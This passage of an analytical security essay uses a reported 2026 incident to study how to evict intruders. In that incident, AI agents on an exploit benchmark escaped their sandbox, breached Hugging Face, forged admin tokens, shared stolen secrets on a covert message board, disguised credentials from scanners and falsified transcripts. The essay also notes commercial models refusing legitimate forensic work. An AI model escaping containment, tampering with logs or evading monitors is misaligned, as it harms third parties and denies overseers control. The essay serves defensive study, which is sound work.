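| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first secrets from Hugging Face |
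| 13 July | Agents copy the package server's signing key (08:46); Hugging Face locks agents out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI carries out most of the removal and links its case to Hugging Face's |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the research model |

### The first clean-up

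The alert on 27 June came from a tool that had detected scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were leaving one another messages on the package server and using the server to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

Aldridge also tells defenders to leave intruders alone at first, but to use that time to prepare a complete removal. OpenAI describes no such preparation. Over the following week, the agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server and shared passwords and results through their message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its importance when they dealt with the server in July.

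The agents used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, along with the add-ons and other changes. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A replacement server was running 5 hours and 26 minutes after they opened the incident. They also blocked the flawed function that had let agents become administrators, and stopped giving new runs the shared password agents had used to exploit it.

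For a single server, this was a quick and fairly thorough simultaneous eviction. Replacing everything also removed footholds that the responders may not have known about. OpenAI mentions one unauthorised account among the responders' findings, but its chronology shows that agents had created two. According to METR, the new server started empty, so the old messages were gone too.

The result lasted less than 47 hours, and that figure overstates how well the defence held, because OpenAI wasn't running the cybersecurity tests for much of that time. It resumed them on 7 July. The earliest agent runs that METR studied began at about 21:00 that evening, three hours before an agent opened a public web page. Agents then found weaknesses in the package server other than the one OpenAI had closed, and used them to reach the internet more freely.

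They soon had a new message board too. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 on 8 July. METR found a little-used board that was active by 17:00 and a main one whose first message appeared at about 23:00. These times may not conflict, because the agent that started the main board had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create folders on the server, and only later used folder names as messages.

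By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face's eviction

Hugging Face had to remove the agents without knowing whose they were. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. Its investigators used AI models to help them work through a log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the agents had touched.

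The company doesn't give the order or timing of these steps, so outsiders can't tell whether it cut off the footholds together or one by one. The eviction seems to have held. Transcripts that METR examined support Hugging Face's statement that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI lists no later break-in at Hugging Face.

But by then the attack was much smaller. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board had stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't been discussing that many of them would run out of budget at the same time.

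Stopping most of the agents didn't end the intrusion or disable the keys they had stolen. Before the stop, agents had copied a key for Hugging Face's private network. Late on 12 July, agents that were still running used it to join the network, and soon after midnight they were downloading the company's source code.

Hugging Face could cancel the keys but could not stop the agents. For six days after Hugging Face locked them out, OpenAI continued to run models that could keep looking for other ways to finish their tasks.

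### A key left in the package server

On the morning of 13 July, agents broke into the rebuilt package server and copied the key it used to sign login tokens. With that key, they could forge an administrator's token whenever they needed one, much as an intruder with the krbtgt key can in a Windows network.

Six days later, agents in a separate run found the key. They used a different model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, but with different later training. Earlier agents had left the encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and a program for forging tokens in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. The new agents used these to become administrators again. OpenAI points out that they didn't need to keep any malware on the server.

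Any agent that came across this foothold could use it, whereas in the earlier cases a foothold belonged to the intruder who had made it. The second intruder at the Office of Personnel Management may also have used what the first had collected, but investigators suspected those two of working together. The earlier agents didn't have to arrange anything with later ones, or even still be running, for the foothold to work.

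The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also took control of the machine that the package server ran on, and at 16:48 one of them created another administrator account. At 17:34, an agent solved its assigned ExploitGym task.

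OpenAI's responders first had to work out that the activity came from ExploitGym, and OpenAI doesn't describe these hours as a deliberate wait. But the delay did as much harm as a planned one, because the agents gained access faster than anyone was removing it.

### The removal of 20 to 29 July

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for the message board. They also shut down six programs that agents had started in OpenAI's cloud systems. The account from the previous afternoon lasted until 00:55, about seven hours after the responders began stopping runs.

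During the rest of the day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere. It initially denied all outbound network access from the research environment where the agents had run. It also cut that environment off from the package server, and later removed the server from the environment. It reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster those machines belonged to, including its database and storage.

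CISA told SolarWinds victims to disconnect their networks first, but OpenAI could begin by stopping the agents. It still needed to restrict the network because a new run might find what earlier runs had left behind. Agents had also created public entry points to part of the research environment, so responders blocked workloads from creating more.

Removing the package server also made the stolen signing key useless, at least there, because no server remained to accept tokens forged with it. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 956 stolen secrets it replaced. If agents had stored a copy of an unreplaced secret somewhere else, it could survive the rebuild and work for any later agent that found it.

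Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using its model family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model), which the earlier search had missed and which was getting little traffic.

The strike window therefore lasted almost ten days, although most of the cuts came on the first day. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from the last checkpoint. But a company can stop its models at the source only if it knows everywhere they are running, and OpenAI twice had to stop more of them after 23 July. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the shutdown covered the different model whose agents had found the signing key.

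Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that agents copied model weights to computers outside the company, where OpenAI couldn't have shut them down.

### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it didn't know which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had accessed any OpenAI data. When OpenAI's own alert came two days later, its responders at first saw no connection to the break-in.

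On 20 July, OpenAI examined files that agents had stored in an account with an outside provider. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account, so three separate pieces of evidence now pointed to one incident.

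OpenAI doesn't say whether any other credentials it found still worked. If any did, Hugging Face's eviction had missed them. OpenAI could help find footholds that were hard to see from the victim's side because it could look at the agents' storage.

### Whether the agents reacted to the responders

The case for simultaneous eviction assumes that intruders notice defensive actions and respond to them. METR's investigators found agents that noticed Hugging Face's lockout but didn't seem to understand it. One saw that a token had expired, considered making another, and decided to wait. A second attributed an error message to maintenance or too much traffic and waited for the service to recover. A third posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked.

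Agents did get round automatic defences. When a scanner rejected a file because it contained a password, an agent looked for a way to disguise it. One agent also considered keeping a method off the board, apparently so that heavy use wouldn't prompt Hugging Face to fix the weakness. This resembles a human intruder's caution, but METR presents it as one of only a few examples of agents trying to avoid human attention.

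On 11 and 12 July, the agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, which they could have used to spy on the response. Scattered Spider uses this kind of access to follow investigations. Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the agents did so.

The agents reacted more elaborately to mass resets. From 9 July, the isolated environments they worked in sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, often in waves. METR doesn't establish the cause, though the agents' own tampering may have caused some resets. OpenAI removed some technical details from this part of METR's account.

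An agent that had gone through a reset asked on the board whether anyone could trigger one deliberately. Another volunteered to try and never reported back, and others then warned against repeating the experiment. Agents then collected reports of resets and tried to predict the next wave, mostly without success. One built a system that posted regular signals to the board, so that a sudden silence would show when a reset had happened.

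The agents were trying to understand the resets and, if possible, use them. They had built easier-to-attack versions of their target programs and placed them on the package server. Some agents hoped a reset would load these in place of the originals. METR couldn't tell whether this would have worked. If it had, a responder who restarted the targets to clean them would have installed the agents' versions.

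A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. Some agents saved notes there for this reason, and one found messages it couldn't remember sending. Restarting every sandbox would not have removed what the agents had learned together, so responders also had to delete the board or cut off access to it.

This is evidence that agents adapted to obstacles, but it contains very little sign that they watched the people responding. It has two main limitations. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because they were too long for people to read in the time available. It warns that the model made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view. METR's review also stopped at 13 July, so nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of how agents behaved on 19 July, as responders closed in.

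### New runs and old habits

The agents involved in the events of 8 July were mostly or entirely new, the server was empty, and the weakness they used was different, so the events don't fit the pattern of an intruder returning after an eviction. A second package server, which agents had used for messages in June, may have survived the clean-up, but OpenAI doesn't say what happened to it. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server also failed on 6 July, before the cybersecurity tests resumed. If agents made them, some other runs must have continued through the clean-up.

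A simpler explanation is that OpenAI started the same test again. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, and METR cites the test creators' estimate that 30 to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the board.

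According to METR, the July experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. With that many attempts, only one agent has to find a weakness, because the others can then learn of it from the board. No agent would have needed to remember the server OpenAI had replaced or know that anyone had tried to stop its predecessors.

The agents also misunderstood how they were scored. They quickly worked out how to calculate the answer to every task, but believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated answers and received full marks. According to METR, most joined the attack on Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. Closing a weakness in the server did not correct the agents' mistaken belief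 or remove their reason for attacking.

Training may also have contributed. The research model learned partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did to complete them. OpenAI had trained the model when agents could already use the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program, found a way to copy the original, and was rewarded for it.

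OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data without permission, rose sharply. The company thinks this made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

That is plausible but not established. The rise is a correlation within one training run, measured by the company that did the training, and METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose. The agent that started the main board took seven hours to go from creating folders to using them for messages, and its recorded reasoning reads as if the idea was new to it. The tendency could still be learned, since training can give a model a habit without leaving it any memory of where the habit came from.

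The model used on 19 July had different later training, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack on Hugging Face. So the behaviour wasn't limited to the research model, though all these models may have picked up similar habits. The instructions and software a model runs with also seem to matter a great deal. In OpenAI's early experiments after the incident, using those from its public products reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

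An experiment could help separate the two explanations. In the same securely isolated environment, OpenAI could give unsolvable tasks to versions of the research model saved before and after agents first used the package server this way. If only the later versions tried to build a message board, training would be the likelier cause. OpenAI had sensibly contained the model by encrypting it and withdrawing it even from its own researchers. But this also kept METR's team from querying it, which would have provided the best evidence.

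If the training explanation is right, the foothold would be a learned habit, which the model would keep wherever its weights run, even on rebuilt servers. Unlike a stolen key, the habit gives no access by itself. The model would still need a task it can't finish and a system with a weakness. OpenAI's decision to also stop the derived models would make sense under this explanation, since they might have inherited the habit.

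OpenAI removed the test, the server and the model within days of one another, so the outcome can't show which step mattered most.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions again, this time through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the incident based on OpenAI's report. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool returned nothing useful. It tried several other methods, then discovered that it could send questions to a public chatbot. After a successful test, it sent 18 more questions, including four about ways to reach the web.

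This was a much smaller incident, with no sign that the agent used anything left over from July. It still followed a similar pattern, in which an agent couldn't finish its task with the tools provided and began testing the network. This agent wasn't taking ExploitGym or being rewarded for escaping. OpenAI said the training already penalised this behaviour correctly.

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff responding to a serious alert should pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule applied here, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

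OpenAI then took much stronger measures than it had in early July. It abandoned training of the model involved and paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as all use of them with tools. The pause lasted until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. It also added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked the agent's route.

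According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the September incident. That date needs some caution, since UA.News puts the incident on 2 September, whereas OpenAI's report puts it on 20 September. In July, OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests the day after rebuilding the server.

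UA.News also reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Some of that activity may be unrelated to the July incident. But in August, OpenAI had described only limited access to outside services other than Hugging Face, so it was still finding new cases in its review more than a month after shutting the agents down.

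## What machine speed changes for the defender

On 26 June, OpenAI's agents became administrators of the package server at 20:15. They had created one administrator account of their own by 20:28 and another by 20:37. Nine days later, OpenAI's responders took almost five and a half hours to replace the server. An intruder that can create a foothold in 13 minutes could create about 25 in that time if it kept its access throughout.

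Simultaneous eviction therefore has a timing condition. Let S be the strike window and R the intruder's reaction time, which runs from the first cut to the moment the intruder has a new foothold that isn't on the defenders' list. The eviction is simultaneous in practice only if

S < R.

If S is longer, the intruder can use a foothold the defenders haven't reached yet to replace the ones they have closed, so the removal is piecemeal however carefully they planned it.

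The intruder's reaction time covers noticing the cut, deciding what to do and doing it. Defenders can't control any of these directly, but they can shorten S. Against an outside intruder, they can do this by disconnecting the network first. Scripting the cuts in advance also helps, since a script can disable twenty accounts in seconds.

### How fast intruders move

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, which is how long the intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminals in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In its summary of the same research, CrowdStrike describes the average as 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of entry, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in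 minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule gives defenders an hour to contain and remove an intruder, about twice the 2025 average breakout time.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may install ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over. The 22-second figure describes a minority of cases, since the pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

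Neither figure measures how quickly an intruder reacts to defenders. Breakout time starts when the intruder enters the network, and the hand-off doesn't involve defenders. An intruder who already has passwords and a map of the network might react faster than a newcomer breaks out, while one who isn't watching the defenders might not react for days. But the fast hand-off means a second group may have its own foothold within half a minute, so a team that plans only for the first group could miss the second, as the Office of Personnel Management did.

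Both companies also sell rapid detection and response, so they benefit when customers worry about speed. Their figures come from their own cases, which may not be typical.

Criminals became this fast largely through preparation and division of labour rather than AI. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches became the direct result of AI, although attackers were using it.

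There is less evidence on intrusions run by AI agents, and so far it doesn't show them reacting in seconds. In an intrusion on 10 May 2026, an attacker's agent apparently got from a public web application to a company database in under an hour, according to *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, the security company Zero Hunt's retelling of research by another company, Sysdig. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters.

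| Who | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, 2025 | Fastest breakout | 27 seconds |
| OpenAI's agents, 26 June | From administrator access to two new accounts | 13 and 22 minutes |
| Criminals, 2025 | Average breakout | 29 minutes |
| An attacker's AI agent, May 2026 | From entry to data theft | Under an hour |
| OpenAI's responders, 5–6 July | From opening the incident to a replacement server | 5 hours 26 minutes |
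| OpenAI's responders, 19 July | From the alert to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Barracuda's intruders, 2023 | From the first clean-up patches to altered malware | About a day |
| The Democratic National Committee's defenders, 2016 | The planned eviction | About three days |

The last two rows show how the old rule could work. Defenders who disconnected the network and cut off all access within a few hours could finish before an intruder like Barracuda's adapted. If an intruder can adapt in 20 minutes, an eviction that takes several hours is far too slow unless something stops the intruder first.

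### Whether the old assumptions still hold

The rule assumes that an intruder reacts slowly. The July agents were quick to use what they found, but slow to understand what defenders were doing. They posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets, but when Hugging Face locked them out, some took it for a temporary fault and waited. Defenders can't count on this, since an attacker could tell agents to treat every failed login as a sign of discovery. An attentive agent could also have noticed a lost connection within seconds, because a program the agents installed on Hugging Face's machines collected new instructions every five seconds.

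Defenders often evict intruders at a weekend, when fewer employees need the network and a human intruder may be off duty. But the July agents took about two thirds of their actions on a weekend. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July and 3,892 on the Sunday, based on Hugging Face's reconstruction. On the Saturday, the agents took an action every 11 seconds on average.

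METR found that the agents' activity rose as OpenAI launched more batches of them on 10 and 11 July and fell after many runs ended. The agents weren't choosing the weekend to avoid people, as ransomware groups do. An AI intruder is quiet when nobody is running it. The defenders did have quiet hours, at least at weekends. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday, and so did its September incident. Four dates are too few to show a pattern, but they are a reason to staff weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

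Human intruders also tend to work in small teams, which can't defend forty footholds at once. This is partly why a coordinated strike is effective. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, so there could have been one for every foothold. But like any large team, they needed managing. One agent complained that too much work was being duplicated and took on the job of assigning tasks. METR estimates that while this agent was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. The agents also developed rules for claiming a task or telling others to stop. This coordination let them try several approaches in parallel, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

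The need for an outside operator held up better. The models ran on OpenAI's computers, so the agents could control Hugging Face's machines only through a connection. That connection was hard to block selectively because the program fetched its instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, where the traffic would look ordinary. Hugging Face also says the control channel kept moving between public services. Disconnecting the infected machines completely would still have cut the connection.

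Some malware now queries an AI model while it runs, including two families that Kutscher says do so to avoid detection. If the model is hosted elsewhere, disconnection cuts that link too. Kutscher also describes a program that looked for AI command-line tools already on the victim's machine and gave them prepared instructions. If such a tool runs a model locally, the model can keep directing the intrusion after the network is disconnected. Few organisations have the hardware to run a highly capable model, but AI companies do, so the assumption that disconnection cuts off the intruder's operator is weakest for them.

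The last assumption is that an intruder who loses access needs time and skill to get it back. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI models can carry out a whole intrusion on simulated networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives spring 2026 results for a 32-step attack on an imaginary company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a shorter attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that attack before.

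An attacker with such a model wouldn't need to bring back a scarce expert after an eviction. The attacker could start the whole attack again, and start another if that one failed. AISI cautions that the results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems. The results also don't measure recovery after an eviction. A more direct test would let defenders remove footholds during the attack and would measure how long the model takes to replace them.

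The July agents could also pass on the methods they found. On 11 July, agents in other test runs reproduced the technique that had first exposed Hugging Face's secrets. Fixing the weakness that a shared method exploits stops all the agents from using it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's description of the agent's actions once inside as "a standard escalation shape". Familiar defences against those actions still work, but the agents can search them for gaps more often.

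### Weaknesses of AI intruders

The number of attempts also made the agents conspicuous. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), and each failure is a chance for defenders to notice an intruder. Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the attack by connecting several signals, and at OpenAI the agents used the package server so heavily that it broke down.

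An intruder's noise helps the defender only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw the scanning on 27 June and let the run continue. Many failed actions can also hide the few that succeeded, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from what it calls decoy activity.

The agents also needed a lot of computing power. METR counts tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and OpenAI let some of them reason far more than its public products allow. A criminal would have to buy or steal that much computing power, and either could attract attention. This probably limits very large attacks for now, but it is less of an obstacle to a single agent like the one in the May intrusion.

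### When new footholds keep appearing

The earlier model of waiting assumed a fixed number of footholds. Suppose instead that the intruder creates an average of μ new ones per day, while defenders find each unknown foothold at a rate of λ per day. As before, the numbers are invented.

If there are U unknown footholds, the defenders find λU a day on average. When U is small, the intruder adds footholds faster than the defenders find them, and when U is large, the reverse happens. The number therefore settles where μ = λU, at an average of μ/λ. It keeps varying around that average, and if footholds appear and turn up at random, it follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that there are no unknown footholds at a given moment is then

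e^(−μ/λ).

If the intruder makes footholds at rate μ and defenders find them at rate λ, a single strike that closes every known foothold succeeds with probability e^(−μ/λ). This is about 90% if μ/λ is 0.1, 37% if it is 1, and 0.0045% if it is 10. For a 90% chance, defenders have to find footholds about ten times as fast as the intruder makes them.

The table shows what waiting achieves if the intruder starts with three footholds and the defenders take ten days on average to find each one (λ = 0.1).

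| Day of the strike | No new footholds | One every 100 days | One every 10 days | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13% | 12% | 8% | 0.08% |
| 14 | 43% | 40% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 86% | 78% | 33% | 0.006% |
| 60 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

With a new foothold every ten days, waiting from day 30 to day 60 adds only four percentage points to the defenders' chance of success. By day 30 they have found nearly all the original footholds, and those still unknown are mostly recent. With a new foothold every day, the chance peaks at about 0.13% on the fourth day, then falls as new footholds outnumber the old ones the defenders find.

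OpenAI's clean-up gives a rough real-world rate for new footholds. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July. If agents created them all after taking over the rebuilt server on 13 July, they added about three a day, not counting other kinds of foothold. To have a 90% chance of knowing about every such account at a given moment, defenders would have to find each one within about 47 minutes on average. The real task is easier because defenders can list all accounts at once, but such a list doesn't show stolen passwords and keys.

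Assuming a constant μ also favors the defenders, because an intruder can use each foothold to make others. Suppose each foothold produces another every ten days on average, defenders find each in five days on average, and the intruder starts with three unknown footholds. If the defenders wait to remove any, the average number of unknown footholds falls from 3 to about 2.4 by the fifth day and then rises. After 30 days, the intruder has about 60 footholds, of which 20 are unknown.

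If the defenders instead close each foothold as soon as they find it, that foothold can't produce any more, so the average number left after 30 days is about 0.15. In this example, piecemeal removal does far better, provided the intruder doesn't react. If closing footholds tips off the intruder, the remaining ones may become harder to find. Holding back would leave fewer unknown footholds after 30 days only if piecemeal removal raised the average time to find one from five days to more than 27.

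Aldridge in effect argues that a tip-off can do this much damage, and against a patient human spy it might. The delay does more harm when the intruder multiplies quickly. Neither the calculation nor any published measurement shows how much harder a tip-off makes the defenders' search.

Defenders may also be able to keep most of the benefit of a planned eviction if they first isolate the affected part of the network so completely that the intruder can't create new footholds. In the model, μ then drops to zero and waiting helps again. With ten unknown footholds on average and λ still at 0.1, defenders have a 90% chance of having found them all after about 46 days, as in the earlier model. If they can find each one in a day on average, they need less than five days. If the isolation holds, the intruder also can't steal data during the search, so waiting is much less harmful.

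Isolation has to be fast and cover enough of the network, because a partial block lets the intruder keep making footholds elsewhere. Automatic isolation can provide the speed. A total shutdown covers everything inside the organisation, including footholds nobody has found, as long as the intruder can't use any of the systems during the shutdown. Neither measure removes the footholds, so defenders still have to clean up before they reconnect.

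### Faster investigations

Defenders can also increase λ. Hugging Face says its AI analysis of the attackers' log took hours instead of the usual days. A similar tenfold speedup in finding footholds would raise the chance in the model from 37% to 90% when the intruder makes a new foothold every ten days. If the intruder also became ten times faster, the chance would return to 37%.

Hugging Face's claim is plausible, since language models are well suited to reading thousands of similar log entries, but the company hasn't published an error rate or a comparison with human analysts. It first tried commercial models over the internet. The work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked many of the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they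 refused much of the work.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept attack data and stolen passwords inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. Losing even a few hours to refused requests matters because the intruder needs only minutes.

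Large incidents can be expensive to investigate this way. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free of charge, to study about 1,300 transcripts and the message board. According to Arent's notes on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, the company's own review covered more than 7 billion agent runs and used more than 3 million hours of processor time. Few victims could afford anything close to this. But Hugging Face's log was small by comparison, which suggests that an ordinary victim's task may be more manageable.

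An AI intruder can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. It found small-scale instances of this in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both findings may be right, since a transcript and a monitoring log can record the same action separately. For scoping, defenders should prefer logs that the intruder can't write to, because even a fast AI analyst will produce a wrong list of footholds if it relies on false records.

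AI can also help before an intrusion. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for faulty settings in a test version of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Such fixes leave the intruder fewer options, which lowers μ and improves the ratio just as much as a faster search for footholds would.

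None of this shortens an eviction if defenders don't know they have an intruder. Kutscher reports that intruders in 2025 stayed undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. In 48% of cases, someone other than the victim's own staff was the first to find evidence of the intrusion.

### Automatic containment

After the July incident, OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff then have 30 minutes to check the alert. If both steps take the full time, an hour passes, enough for two average breakouts. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff don't respond soon after an alert.

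According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after the attack, when it already knew what to look for. An alert might not have stopped the attack, given the decision on 27 June and the failure of the automatic stop in September.

There is much less evidence about wrongful shutdowns. OpenAI doesn't publish how often its monitor stops or flags harmless work, and Hugging Face gives no false-alarm rate for its own detection system. In the best-documented mistake of the July case, automatic filters blocked legitimate work by Hugging Face's investigators during an emergency because it resembled an attack.

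False alarms are hard to avoid when few machines are compromised. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines, one of which is compromised on a given day. Its detection tool catches 99% of compromised machines and flags one clean machine in a thousand. That day, the tool will flag about ten clean machines and probably the compromised one, so each alert has about a 9% chance of being right.

Whether defenders should act automatically on an alert that has a 9% chance of being right depends on how disruptive the action is. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is right, and D the disruption if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)D. Suppose stopping a real intruder prevents 1,000 units of harm. If wrongly isolating a laptop causes 1 unit of disruption, defenders should isolate it whenever p is above about 0.1%. If wrongly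 shutting down the whole network causes 500 units, p has to be above about 33%. A 9% chance is therefore enough to justify isolating the laptop automatically, but not shutting down the network.

More evidence can justify a broader response. If a second, independent tool with the same error rates also flags the machine, the chance that it is compromised rises from 9% to about 99%. Real tools often make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. A second warning also doesn't show whether the intruder has spread far enough to need a shutdown. Still, the added certainty is one reason to automate small steps on a single warning and broader ones only when several warnings agree.

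If an automatic stop ends one of OpenAI's tests by mistake, OpenAI loses some computing time but can run the test again. A hospital or payments company has much more to lose from a mistaken disconnection, so it has more reason to have a person decide before a total shutdown. To save time, that person can decide in advance which combination of warnings would justify one.

Intruders can also target automatic containment. An intruder who learns what triggers it might set it off to disrupt the victim, or stay just below the threshold. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the monitoring tool less than three hours after it raised the alert, though OpenAI doesn't report that they used them to disable the tool. The controls that isolate machines should therefore run on separate systems, with credentials that an intruder on the monitored network can't reach.

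## Acting on many networks at once: evidence from botnet takedowns

A botnet is a set of compromised machines, usually belonging to many owners, that one operator controls remotely. Police, courts and technology companies have shut down botnets for well over a decade. These takedowns are the closest real-world precedent for evicting an intruder from many organisations at once.

Defenders inside one organisation can disconnect the network, reinstall the machines and change every password, but nobody has that authority over a million machines around the world, and most of the owners don't know their machines are infected. Takedowns therefore usually target the command-and-control servers, since there are far fewer of them than victims. OpenAI had a similar central point of control in July 2026, because its agents' models ran on its own computers. If an intruder had no central command channel,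 defenders would have no such point to target.

### Why every channel has to go

An FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021) describes how infected machines in the Emotet botnet contacted their operators. The malware on each machine carried a list of dozens of servers and tried them in turn about every 15 minutes. Most were hacked web servers whose owners apparently didn't know about the hack. The listed servers relayed messages to servers that the operators rented, from which the operators could send out new versions of the malware.

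Suppose an infected machine has a list of 40 servers and defenders shut down 39. At its next check, the machine can still reach the last server and pick up a new list, so the operator could regain control of the botnet in about 15 minutes. As on a single network, defenders have to finish the takedown before the intruder can react.

Even if defenders have an independent 99% chance of cutting off each of 128 servers, their chance of cutting off all of them is only about 28%.

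Malware may also have a reserve channel that it uses only when the normal one fails. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) developed a way to find such channels before a takedown. They ran malware in a laboratory and made the domain names it used to find its servers appear to no longer exist. Some programs kept trying the same names, while others moved on to a short reserve list. If a program contacted many more addresses when it ran for twice as long, it was probably generating new names by a formula or getting directions from other infected machines. The method classified 97% of 595 samples correctly, but the researchers had designed its rules using those same samples.

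A short list of reserve domain names gives defenders only a few more to seize, but a formula that generates new names makes much more work for them. Later versions of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 possible names a day, and a working group had to register all of them before the operator could. If infected machines can pass instructions to one another, seizing names doesn't stop them, and defenders also have to disrupt that communication.

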